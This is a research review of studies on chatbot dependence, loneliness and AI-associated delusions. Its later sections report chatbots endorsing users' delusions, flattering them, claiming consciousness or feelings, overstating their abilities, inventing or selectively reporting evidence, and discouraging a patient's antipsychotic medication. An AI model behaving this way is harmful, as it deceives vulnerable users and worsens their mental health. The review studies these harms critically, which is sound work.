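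Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting scores, which accounts for many existing differences between people but not for later events, such as a break-up in week two. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so the starting score includes any dependence that formed in that week. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* reports that Cathy Mengying Fang, who led the trial, was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily harms users.

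To separate cause from symptom, researchers must assign how much people use a chatbot, ideally including a group that uses none. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) partly did this in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. They asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi about emotional and social matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while another 60 carried on as usual. The two groups were balanced on gender, previous AI use and mental health conditions. Among the active users, attachment to the assistant rose by 33 percentage points.

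That is a large change, but the instructions probably explain part of it. One suggested activity was to try to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the AI. The active users also rated the assistant they had used, while the others rated AI in general. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and the researchers had deliberately recruited lonely people. The study shows that people who use a general-purpose assistant for emotional support can come to report attachment to it within weeks, but not how often this happens when nobody has asked them to use it that way.

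### From routine use to emotional reliance

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional dependence on AI often develops by accident. For example, a worker asks a chatbot for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is for, and gets a sympathetic reply. The next time she is upset, she remembers that reply and that the chatbot is available at midnight. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning each choice makes the same choice more likely later.

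Part of their evidence is an analysis of an online community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not been looking for one. But such a community consists of people who ended up with one, so the analysis can't show how many others ask for help with emails for years without ever coming to treat the assistant as a companion.

Experiments test the second half of the argument, that one supportive conversation makes the next more likely. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 944 people were randomly assigned to spend five minutes discussing a recent emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. But participants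 answered right after the conversation, and few people who talk to a chatbot would otherwise talk to a stranger.

The same researchers also examined answers from the 981 people in the 28-day MIT–OpenAI trial. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human. They could choose both.

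| Assigned topics | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The middle row supports the argument about routine use. These people could talk about anything, and only about one in ten of their conversations were for emotional support, yet their preference for AI rose by 9.5 points. The bottom row limits the argument, because a month of daily conversation on impersonal subjects did not make people more eager to confide in an AI. Routine use seems to shift preferences when some of it turns personal.

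Despite random assignment, the personal-topics group was already 11 points more willing to choose an AI than the non-personal group before the trial began, a bigger gap than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. The analysis adjusted for that gap, but it included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and selective dropout could have made the groups less comparable. Shi and colleagues also note that they measured stated preferences, not whom people actually turned to. Being willing to discuss a problem with a chatbot is far from dependence, and the assigned topic had no significant effect on emotional dependence scores in the same trial.

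### Do the questionnaires mistake enthusiasm for dependence?

A sceptic could say that these studies treat ordinary enthusiasm as a disorder, because anyone who loves a useful product will use it often, want it to be available and be annoyed when it isn't. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) partly share this concern. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, they warn that scales adapted from research on substance addiction risk treating normal chatbot use as an illness.

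Some questionnaire items can lead readers to confuse attachment with dependence. A scale described in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes a statement about being sad and anxious for fear of losing the connection with the AI, which suggests dependence. It also asks whether people regard the AI as an emotional companion, but a contented user could agree with that without being dependent.

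Milton and colleagues' results suggest that the scales can also err in the opposite direction. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, and their questions included items from the emotional dependence and problematic use scales used in the MIT–OpenAI studies. The 74 respondents who described themselves as dependent on chatbots used them several times a day and had more positive views of AI than the rest. If the scales simply measured enthusiasm, this group should have scored as dependent, but its overall score on every dependence scale was on the "disagree" side.

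These young people seem to have meant something other than emotional need by "dependence". They described turning to the chatbot first, giving it their schoolwork and decisions, and feeling their own skills weaken. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. Young people who depend on chatbots in this way will score low on a scale of emotional need, and those scores aren't necessarily wrong.

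The objection applies more strongly to how researchers interpret averages. When most people score between 1 and 2 out of 5, a higher average among heavy users may only mean that more of them "disagree" with statements that others "strongly disagree" with. A statistically significant difference does not show that anyone is dependent. The definition of dependence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is much more demanding and involves intense emotional need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings.

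Reading the conversations also doesn't show whether repeated use creates attachment or dependence. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, one user complained that the companion no longer sent poems and flowers. Another was sad that there seemed to be nobody but an AI to confide in. The first user could just have been disappointed by a software update, and the second could have been lonely and using the chatbot sensibly.

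Kirk and colleagues measured liking and wanting separately, which partly answers the sceptic because people who simply enjoy the product increasingly over time don't fit the dependency profile. But the profile also excludes anyone who becomes dependent while still enjoying every session. Questions about consequences, such as whether a person has lost sleep because of the chatbot or has tried and failed to cut down, would separate enthusiasm from dependence more directly.

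## Does talking to a chatbot for weeks or months make people lonelier?

People often feel less lonely for a while after talking to a chatbot. Studies lasting weeks have mostly found no lasting relief, and the largest trial found that daily personal conversations left people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. Both can be true because the main evidence of relief comes from asking people how they feel just before and after a conversation.

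Loneliness is the gap between the social connection a person has and the connection they want. It differs from isolation, since a person can feel lonely in a crowded house or be content alone. Researchers usually measure loneliness with a questionnaire such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which asks how often people feel left out or lack companionship. They measure isolation by counting things like meals eaten alone.

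### Relief after a single conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence in favour of companion chatbots. In one experiment, people talked to an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing, and rated their loneliness before and after. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. It also gave people more relief than they had predicted.

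In another experiment, the researchers compared a caring companion they had built with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simple bot that could do only basic tasks. The results suggest that loneliness fell partly because the companion handled conversation well, but mostly because people felt heard.

In a week-long experiment, the companion consistently reduced loneliness. But this experiment also relied on ratings before and after interaction, and a week of short-lived improvements may not produce a lasting one. A user could feel less lonely after talking to the companion each evening and be as lonely as ever by the next afternoon.

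Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo also found in an experiment that using Replika eased loneliness. The psychology news site PsyPost points out that all their participants were college students, and that they probably knew which group the researchers expected to improve.

### A month of daily personal conversations

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a much larger and longer test. Half of a sample of French adults were randomly assigned to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The sample had 12,365 people, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

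After four weeks, the people assigned to talk to an AI were lonelier, less satisfied with life and in a lower mood than the others. They ate dinner alone more often and, Osmonbekov reports, spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated their AI conversations as pleasant.

The researchers published their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), before the conversations began, so readers can check whether they chose their outcomes after seeing the results. Loneliness, life satisfaction and depressed mood were all primary outcomes, the main ones a trial sets out to test. Dinners alone was a secondary outcome, one of three measures of isolation alongside lunches alone and meetings with friends or relatives. The paper's abstract describes the effects as consistently adverse across categories of outcome, but it omits the lunches and meetings. That would be worrying if those measures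 had improved, though Osmonbekov's report about time with friends also points to an adverse effect. The abstract also omits happiness, another primary outcome.

The researchers also had not committed to predicting harm. They wrote in their plan that the conversations might help people work through their concerns, but might also replace human company or encourage people to dwell on problems.

The effects may still be small, because a trial of this size can detect very slight differences. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest difference that a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

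2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.) The researchers planned for 10,000 people and expected a fifth to drop out, leaving 4,000 in each group. That gives 0.06 standard deviations. Their short version of the UCLA scale has three questions and runs from 3 to 9. If scores had a standard deviation of two points, a difference of 0.06 would be about 0.12 points, as if one person in eight had given a one-step lonelier answer to one question. The abstract calls the rise in AI use substantial but does not say the same of the rise in loneliness.

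Imperfect compliance reduces the average effect further. The main analysis compares everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they followed the instructions. If only half of the first group changed their behaviour, an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations would mean an effect of 0.10 among those who did. Participants reported their own compliance, and the researchers never saw the conversations.

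Dropout could also distort the comparison, for example if people who enjoyed the conversations were more likely to finish. In a pilot with 1,000 people, dropout did not differ between the groups. The plan for the full trial included a check called Lee bounds, which removes the highest or lowest scores from the group with less dropout to see how far uneven dropout could change the result.

The trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of daily rumination. The first group had to talk about their feelings and concerns every day, while the comparison group had no new daily task. Four weeks of writing about their worries in a notebook might also have lowered people's mood. Fréget told Osmonbekov that he imagined some AI conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person less inclined to go out or call somebody. The trial does show that asking people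 to have these conversations was, on average, a poor remedy for loneliness.

### Word games, journals and strangers

Two smaller trials gave their comparison groups something to do.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a trial in which 183 people were randomly assigned to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants did their assigned activity an average of 6.6 days a week, which the researchers checked with daily screenshots. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale covering belonging and satisfaction with relationships.

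Replika users did, for a time, want company more than the word-game players did. After one week, they averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale of wanting someone to talk to, support or company, compared with 1.46 for the players. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the third. Chatting with Replika may have made people more eager for human contact, or it may have left them wanting something it had not provided, but the questions do not distinguish between the two.

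*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* tested 296 students in their first semester at a Canadian university. For two weeks, they texted a chatbot called Sam, texted another student or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. The researchers had designed Sam to behave like an ideal supportive friend.

Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Those who texted Sam ended up as lonely as those who kept the journal, according to PsyPost, although their negative mood eased right after the conversations. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li, one of the researchers, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. This is plausible, but the trial did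 not test it separately.

The human pairs also had the advantage of meeting in person at the start, as Metko mentions in a summary of the trial, so each student gained an acquaintance on the same campus at a time when most were looking for friends. The trial shows that this was better than a chatbot, but it doesn't show that texting an anonymous stranger would be better. The comparison between Sam and the journal doesn't have this problem, and it showed no lasting benefit from the chatbot.

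### Lonely people look for chatbots

Surveys regularly find that people who confide in chatbots are lonelier than people who don't. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) reports on a German survey of nearly 3,300 adults that found more loneliness and social isolation among people who used AI for personal conversation, especially men and the young. The French research centre CRÉDOC (2026) also linked emotional use of AI to loneliness, though these users had more active social lives than average.

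As with heavy use and dependence, such surveys can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots, a possibility researchers call reverse causation.

One way to reduce this problem is to follow users from before they started. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares people's language in the year before and the year after they first disclosed using a companion chatbot. The researchers matched them with similar people and calculated

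(users after − users before) − (matched people after − matched people before)

This removes any constant difference between the groups. Users' language showed more interest in other people, but also more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. However, matching can't remove the effect of an event that happens just as someone starts using a chatbot. If a woman moves to a city where she knows nobody, and becomes lonely and downloads Replika in the same month, her loneliness would still show up as an effect of the app.

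*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. It tested both whether chatbot use predicted later changes in loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later changes in chatbot use.

The paper found some evidence that chatbot use predicts loneliness and some that loneliness predicts chatbot use, but on different measures. On a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. One of the researchers told 404 Media that the effects were small and of similar size in both directions. The paper calls its analyses exploratory.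 Loneliness and chatbot use may therefore reinforce each other, but the results depend too much on the choice of questionnaire to establish this.

### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year, surveying 1,182 people at the start and 439 at the end. It adjusted for each person's initial well-being, a measure that included loneliness, life satisfaction and social support.

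People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to still use them heavily a year later, and heavy users at that point had lower well-being. Through this indirect link, each additional standard deviation in initial intensity of use predicted well-being only 0.03 standard deviations lower. Heavy initial use did not directly predict lower well-being a year later.

Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots displace human company. At the second survey, people one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of in-person time went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives an effect through in-person contact of about −0.02. The researchers conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, but their figures don't support "mainly". The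 remaining direct association was −0.06, so in-person contact accounts for less than a third of the total. The direct association was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero.

Reverse causation is also possible. The researchers measured in-person contact only at the end, at the same time as chatbot use and well-being. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year might then have turned to Character.AI, and the data would look the same.

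Nearly two-thirds of participants did not return for the second survey, largely because they had left the recruitment website. People who used chatbots intensively, the group most relevant to this question, were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly, but it cannot fully correct for unmeasured causes of dropout.

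### Taking the chatbot away

Trials that randomly assign people to start using a chatbot rule out reverse causation, but they may provide little evidence about people who already rely on one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore studied the effect of stopping. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and randomly assigned them to have their access to more than thirty AI assistants blocked for either one day or two weeks.

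Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. People in this group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported, although their mood and general psychological well-being did not change significantly.

The participants mostly used ChatGPT for tasks. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. If that explains the result, an assistant could make people slightly lonelier just by removing small reasons to talk to someone, even if they don't use it as a companion.

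The effect was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. This would fit a harm that builds up as habits change over months. However, Zhao and colleagues did not randomly assign account age, and early adopters may differ from other people in many ways.

Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations. This figure is less reliable than the first because 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, but only 66% of the one-day group did. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, and those who gave it up for two weeks may have wanted to report that the effort paid off.

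### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from differences in what they measured. In the student trial, students' mood improved right after they talked to Sam, but the same students' loneliness did not fall over two weeks. De Freitas and colleagues measured something close to the immediate change in mood, while the longer trials measured loneliness over time.

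Sample size explains much of the disagreement among the longer trials. The formula used above for the French trial gives these approximate limits:

| Trial | Length | Comparison | People per group | Smallest difference with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Usual behaviour | 4,000 (planned) | 0.06 standard deviations |
| *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* | 14 days | Journal or human peer | About 99, if equal | 0.40 standard deviations |
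| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Word games | 78 and 77 | 0.45 standard deviations |

Adjusting for people's starting scores would lower these limits somewhat. Even so, the two smaller trials could easily have missed an effect several times the size of the smallest one the French trial could detect. Their null results make a large benefit or harm unlikely, but are consistent with a small increase in loneliness.

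The result also depends on what chatbot use is compared with. Using a chatbot may look helpful next to doing nothing, no better than keeping a one-sentence journal, and worse than talking to a fellow student. The four-week trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues compared versions of a chatbot with one another, so they don't show whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

The type of chatbot is a less likely explanation, because Replika and Sam were both companions, like the chatbot that relieved loneliness in the short experiments, and neither reduced loneliness over several weeks. It is unclear whether duration matters, because none of these trials randomly assigned people to talk for either a few days or several months. The French researchers surveyed people only at the start and end, so the increase in loneliness could have come in the first week or the last.

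### Who might benefit

The case for chatbots is strongest for people who need comfort when nobody is available, because the short experiments show that a conversation can provide it. One might also expect lasting benefits for very isolated people, since a chatbot can't displace company they don't have.

There is little evidence that talking to a chatbot for weeks or months makes people lonelier. Osmonbekov describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness, but mentions no comparison group. By contrast, El Español's *Los 'chatbots' de IA que prometen combatir la soledad pueden acabar agravándola* (2026) reports on a Stanford study of more than 1,100 Character.AI users, in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from chatbots had worse well-being. Worse well-being could also have led them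 to seek that support.

Users can't reliably judge how a chatbot affects their social lives. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the people who saw Replika as most humanlike were the most likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on the social health scale showed no corresponding improvement.

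## How do conversations with a chatbot strengthen delusional beliefs?

A chatbot can strengthen a delusional belief by agreeing with a tentative idea, adding detail to it, and then building on the expanded idea in later replies. This pattern appears in chat logs from people who came to harm, and a mathematical model shows that this pattern could mislead even a perfectly logical user. Researchers still disagree about whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

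Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is broader and can also include hallucinations and disordered speech. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues note in *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) that the reported cases mostly involve delusions, which is why some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis". The common themes are that the user is having a spiritual awakening or has found a hidden truth, that the AI is conscious or godlike, and that the AI returns the user's romantic love.

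### From a tentative idea to a fixed belief

Most reported cases begin with everyday use, according to Au Yeung and colleagues. The invented example of the woman who noticed repeated digits in her electricity bills shows how a conversation might develop from there.

She starts by asking whether the digits could mean anything, and at this point would probably accept a plain no. The chatbot instead praises her for noticing something most people would miss. This makes the question seem worth pursuing, even though the chatbot has not said there is a code.

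She then uploads two years of bills and asks for a pattern. Any long list of numbers contains some pattern, so the chatbot finds one and suggests that the digits match dates in her life. In her next message she makes a stronger claim, that someone at the company is writing to her. The claim rests partly on the chatbot's suggestion, but to her it looks as if she and the chatbot reached the same conclusion independently.

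When the woman's sister calls the idea nonsense, the chatbot tells the woman that some people are not ready to see it. She stops mentioning the code at home, so the person most likely to object no longer hears about it. The woman starts her next conversation with the chatbot more convinced than before.

A real transcript shows something like this last step. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who asked ChatGPT why he was in hospital. It replied that other people could easily mistake the intensity of his experience for a mental health crisis. He later recalled starting to ignore all advice from his family, friends and doctors.

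Dohnány and colleagues call the whole process "bidirectional belief amplification", according to *Characterizing the spiral*. They compare it to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person's delusion passes to someone close to them. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) accepts that such reinforcement is a real risk but objects that most accounts of it focus too narrowly on beliefs.

### What 19 people's chat logs contain

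The most detailed evidence about these conversations comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected chat logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Some answered an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions. This left logs from 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages.

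The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming that the chatbot has feelings. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each relevant code fitted every message, with the three preceding messages as context.

All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, expressed friendship or affection towards it and wrote as if it were conscious. In every log, the chatbot endorsed a delusion, misrepresented what it could do and attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. In 18 of the 19 logs, it repeatedly claimed or implied that it was conscious or had feelings. Fifteen users sent at least five messages expressing romantic interest.

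These findings don't show how delusional conversations differ from others, because Moore and colleagues selected the logs for signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. They warn that many of the behaviours also occur in harmless conversations.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall picture. To check the software, human raters judged 560 messages, and the majority judgment matched the software's classification on 77.9% of them. But half of these were messages the software had already flagged. Among the other 280, which were drawn at random, the software flagged 49 and the majority of raters flagged only 25, so the software probably overestimates how common some behaviours were.

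The software's accuracy also varied by code. Human raters confirmed the label in 13 of the 14 sampled messages it had marked as claiming consciousness, so the estimate that 21.2% of chatbot messages made such claims is fairly trustworthy. They confirmed only 4 of 13 for grand significance, which the software found in 37.5% of chatbot messages.

Moore and colleagues also examined which messages went with longer conversations. For each code, they fitted the equation

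log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the code is present, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. Claims of consciousness, exaggerated abilities and grand significance were also associated with longer conversations.

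The equation cannot establish whether these messages kept people talking. Comparing messages at the same relative point in their conversations is equivalent to comparing the total lengths of those conversations. For example, 500 messages remain halfway through a conversation of 1,000, but only 50 remain halfway through one of 100. Romantic messages may prolong a conversation, or people may become romantic only in conversations that were going to be long anyway.

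The order of messages is somewhat more informative. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was conscious. Users already inclined to see the chatbot as a partner therefore tended to have that view confirmed soon after expressing it.

Some of the users' beliefs also began with the chatbot. One user, relying on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. When the user then decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them.

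### Which side keeps the delusion going

If a chatbot only repeats what a delusional user writes, the user's beliefs would have developed in much the same way without it. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on chat logs from 19 people, collected in the same project. They recorded only whether each message endorsed a delusion, and found that 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' did.

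Their model has four pathways of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party's earlier messages to its own later ones. For a user's message, it takes the form

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and z₂ that of the user's own. The chatbot's messages have a matching equation. Each delusional message raises the relevant z, which then fades by a fixed proportion every turn, and β sets how strongly it counts. If delusional messages arrive faster than their influence fades, the influence builds up.

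| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but only about 22% of that effect remained after one turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, and for about a quarter of its messages, it raised the odds more than sevenfold.

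This is to be expected, since a model's earlier replies are part of its input. The finding also suggests that sycophancy towards the user's latest message is only part of the problem. A chatbot could stop flattering new claims and still keep supporting a delusion it endorsed fifty messages earlier. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply as well as whether it avoids one.

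To test whether chatbots influence users, the researchers refitted their model without the chatbot-to-user pathway. The fit became much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). Chatbots' earlier messages therefore helped predict what users wrote next, even after accounting for the users' own earlier messages.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that prediction does not prove causation. If a user watches a video about cosmic energy and brings it into the chat, both sides may write about it for the next hour without either having steered the other. The labelling could also add to the apparent influence. The software read the three preceding messages before labelling each one, so a mistake about one message could affect the next label.

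The chatbot's influence on itself may also be overstated, because the statistical model allows for differences between people but not between one person's conversations. If the chatbot endorses delusions throughout a man's chat about his destiny but never in his chat about his tax return, the model will attribute some of that consistency to self-influence, even though the cause is the subject of each chat. The finding is a good reason to test for recovery, but it does not establish that self-consistency matters more than sycophancy.

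### Why repeated agreement can persuade a careful person

Someone who changes their mind in response to evidence is normally reasoning well. Repeated agreement exploits this habit. Bayes' rule gives the correct size of each change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the idea is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

In a hypothetical example, a user thinks an idea has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. She assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to confirm a true idea as a false one, so she doubles the odds after each confirming reply.

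| Confirming replies | Her confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 99% |

Each step is reasonable given her assumption, but the assumption is wrong. If the chatbot confirms ideas whether or not they are true, the two chances in the formula are equal, so their ratio is 1. Ten confirming replies are then no evidence, and her probability should still be 10%.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller version of this argument and tests it by simulation. The simulated user wants to know whether a statement about the world is true, and at first gives it a 50% chance. In each round she states an opinion, picked at random with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence that she can't see, each with a 60% chance of pointing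 to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it, and reports one of them. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

An impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced, even if it has to invent evidence. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood.

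This user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. She reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood once she has received 12 more reports for it than against it. She almost never reached that confidence with an impartial chatbot. She reached it significantly more often when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% of its replies, and in half of the conversations when it was always sycophantic. Without any aim of misleading her, the chatbot confirms what she says, which shifts her belief and makes her more likely to say the same thing again.

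The researchers then tested two remedies. One was a factual chatbot that could choose what to report but could not make anything up. Spirals became less common, but even at 10% sycophancy they remained significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot, because the factual chatbot could still mislead the user by selecting which true evidence to report. In the model, when the user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A factual but sycophantic chatbot can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports that opinion, which is 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time.

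The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and she then estimated how sycophantic it was as the conversation went on. This sharply reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. The risk was significantly raised when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it fell again at 60% and above because constant flattery was easy to detect.

Combining the remedies also left some risk when 20% or more of the replies were sycophantic. For an informed user, the factual chatbot was more misleading than the one that invented evidence, probably because selective reporting is harder to notice. Some real users have kept spiralling even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite two such men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose spirals the *New York Times* reported.

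The simulation shows that sycophancy can produce false certainty even when the user's reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Chandra and colleagues cite a benchmark called SycEval for their rough estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. But Au Yeung and colleagues report that, on the same benchmark, models abandoned a correct answer for a user's wrong one only 14.66% of the time.

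The simulated user is also more vulnerable to delusion than most people. She starts out giving the false belief a 50% chance of being true, whereas few people would think it that likely that they had discovered faster-than-light travel. The risk was lower when she started out more sceptical. She also never asks a friend or looks anything up, so the model is most relevant to people who have already stopped listening to anyone else. Chandra and colleagues describe her as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, but a person who gives little weight to anything a chatbot writes would be safer.

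### What doctors have reported

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in August 2023 that chatbots might be risky for people prone to delusions. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that his warning was based on a gut feeling from trying them himself, but that users and especially their relatives have since sent him many accounts that support it. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) describes reports in which chatbots seemed to validate grandiose or persecutory ideas. Doctors have written few detailed case reports so far, and most of the patients had other risk factors.

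*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and, as she grew more convinced, that she was not crazy. Within hours of that exchange she was in a psychiatric hospital, where her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication.

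Three months later, after she had stopped that medication, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling, the delusions came back. She was using ChatGPT heavily again, now with GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate. Pierre and colleagues say that the second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which suggests that her vulnerability mattered a lot. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes an outside psychiatrist, Amandeep Jutla, who thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. In the first episode, however, the logs show that the chatbot helped to build the belief, reply by reply.

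Shah and Morrin's patient, a man in his thirties, had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event and then slept about five hours in total over six nights. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as not to leave his job without a plan. It also told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness. But he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the olanzapine, so the chatbot may have delayed his treatment even if it did not help cause his illness.

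Two other cases involve younger patients. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. After six weeks of treatment he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she developed delusions of grandeur. She also had a fever, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, and her doctors carried out extensive physical tests.

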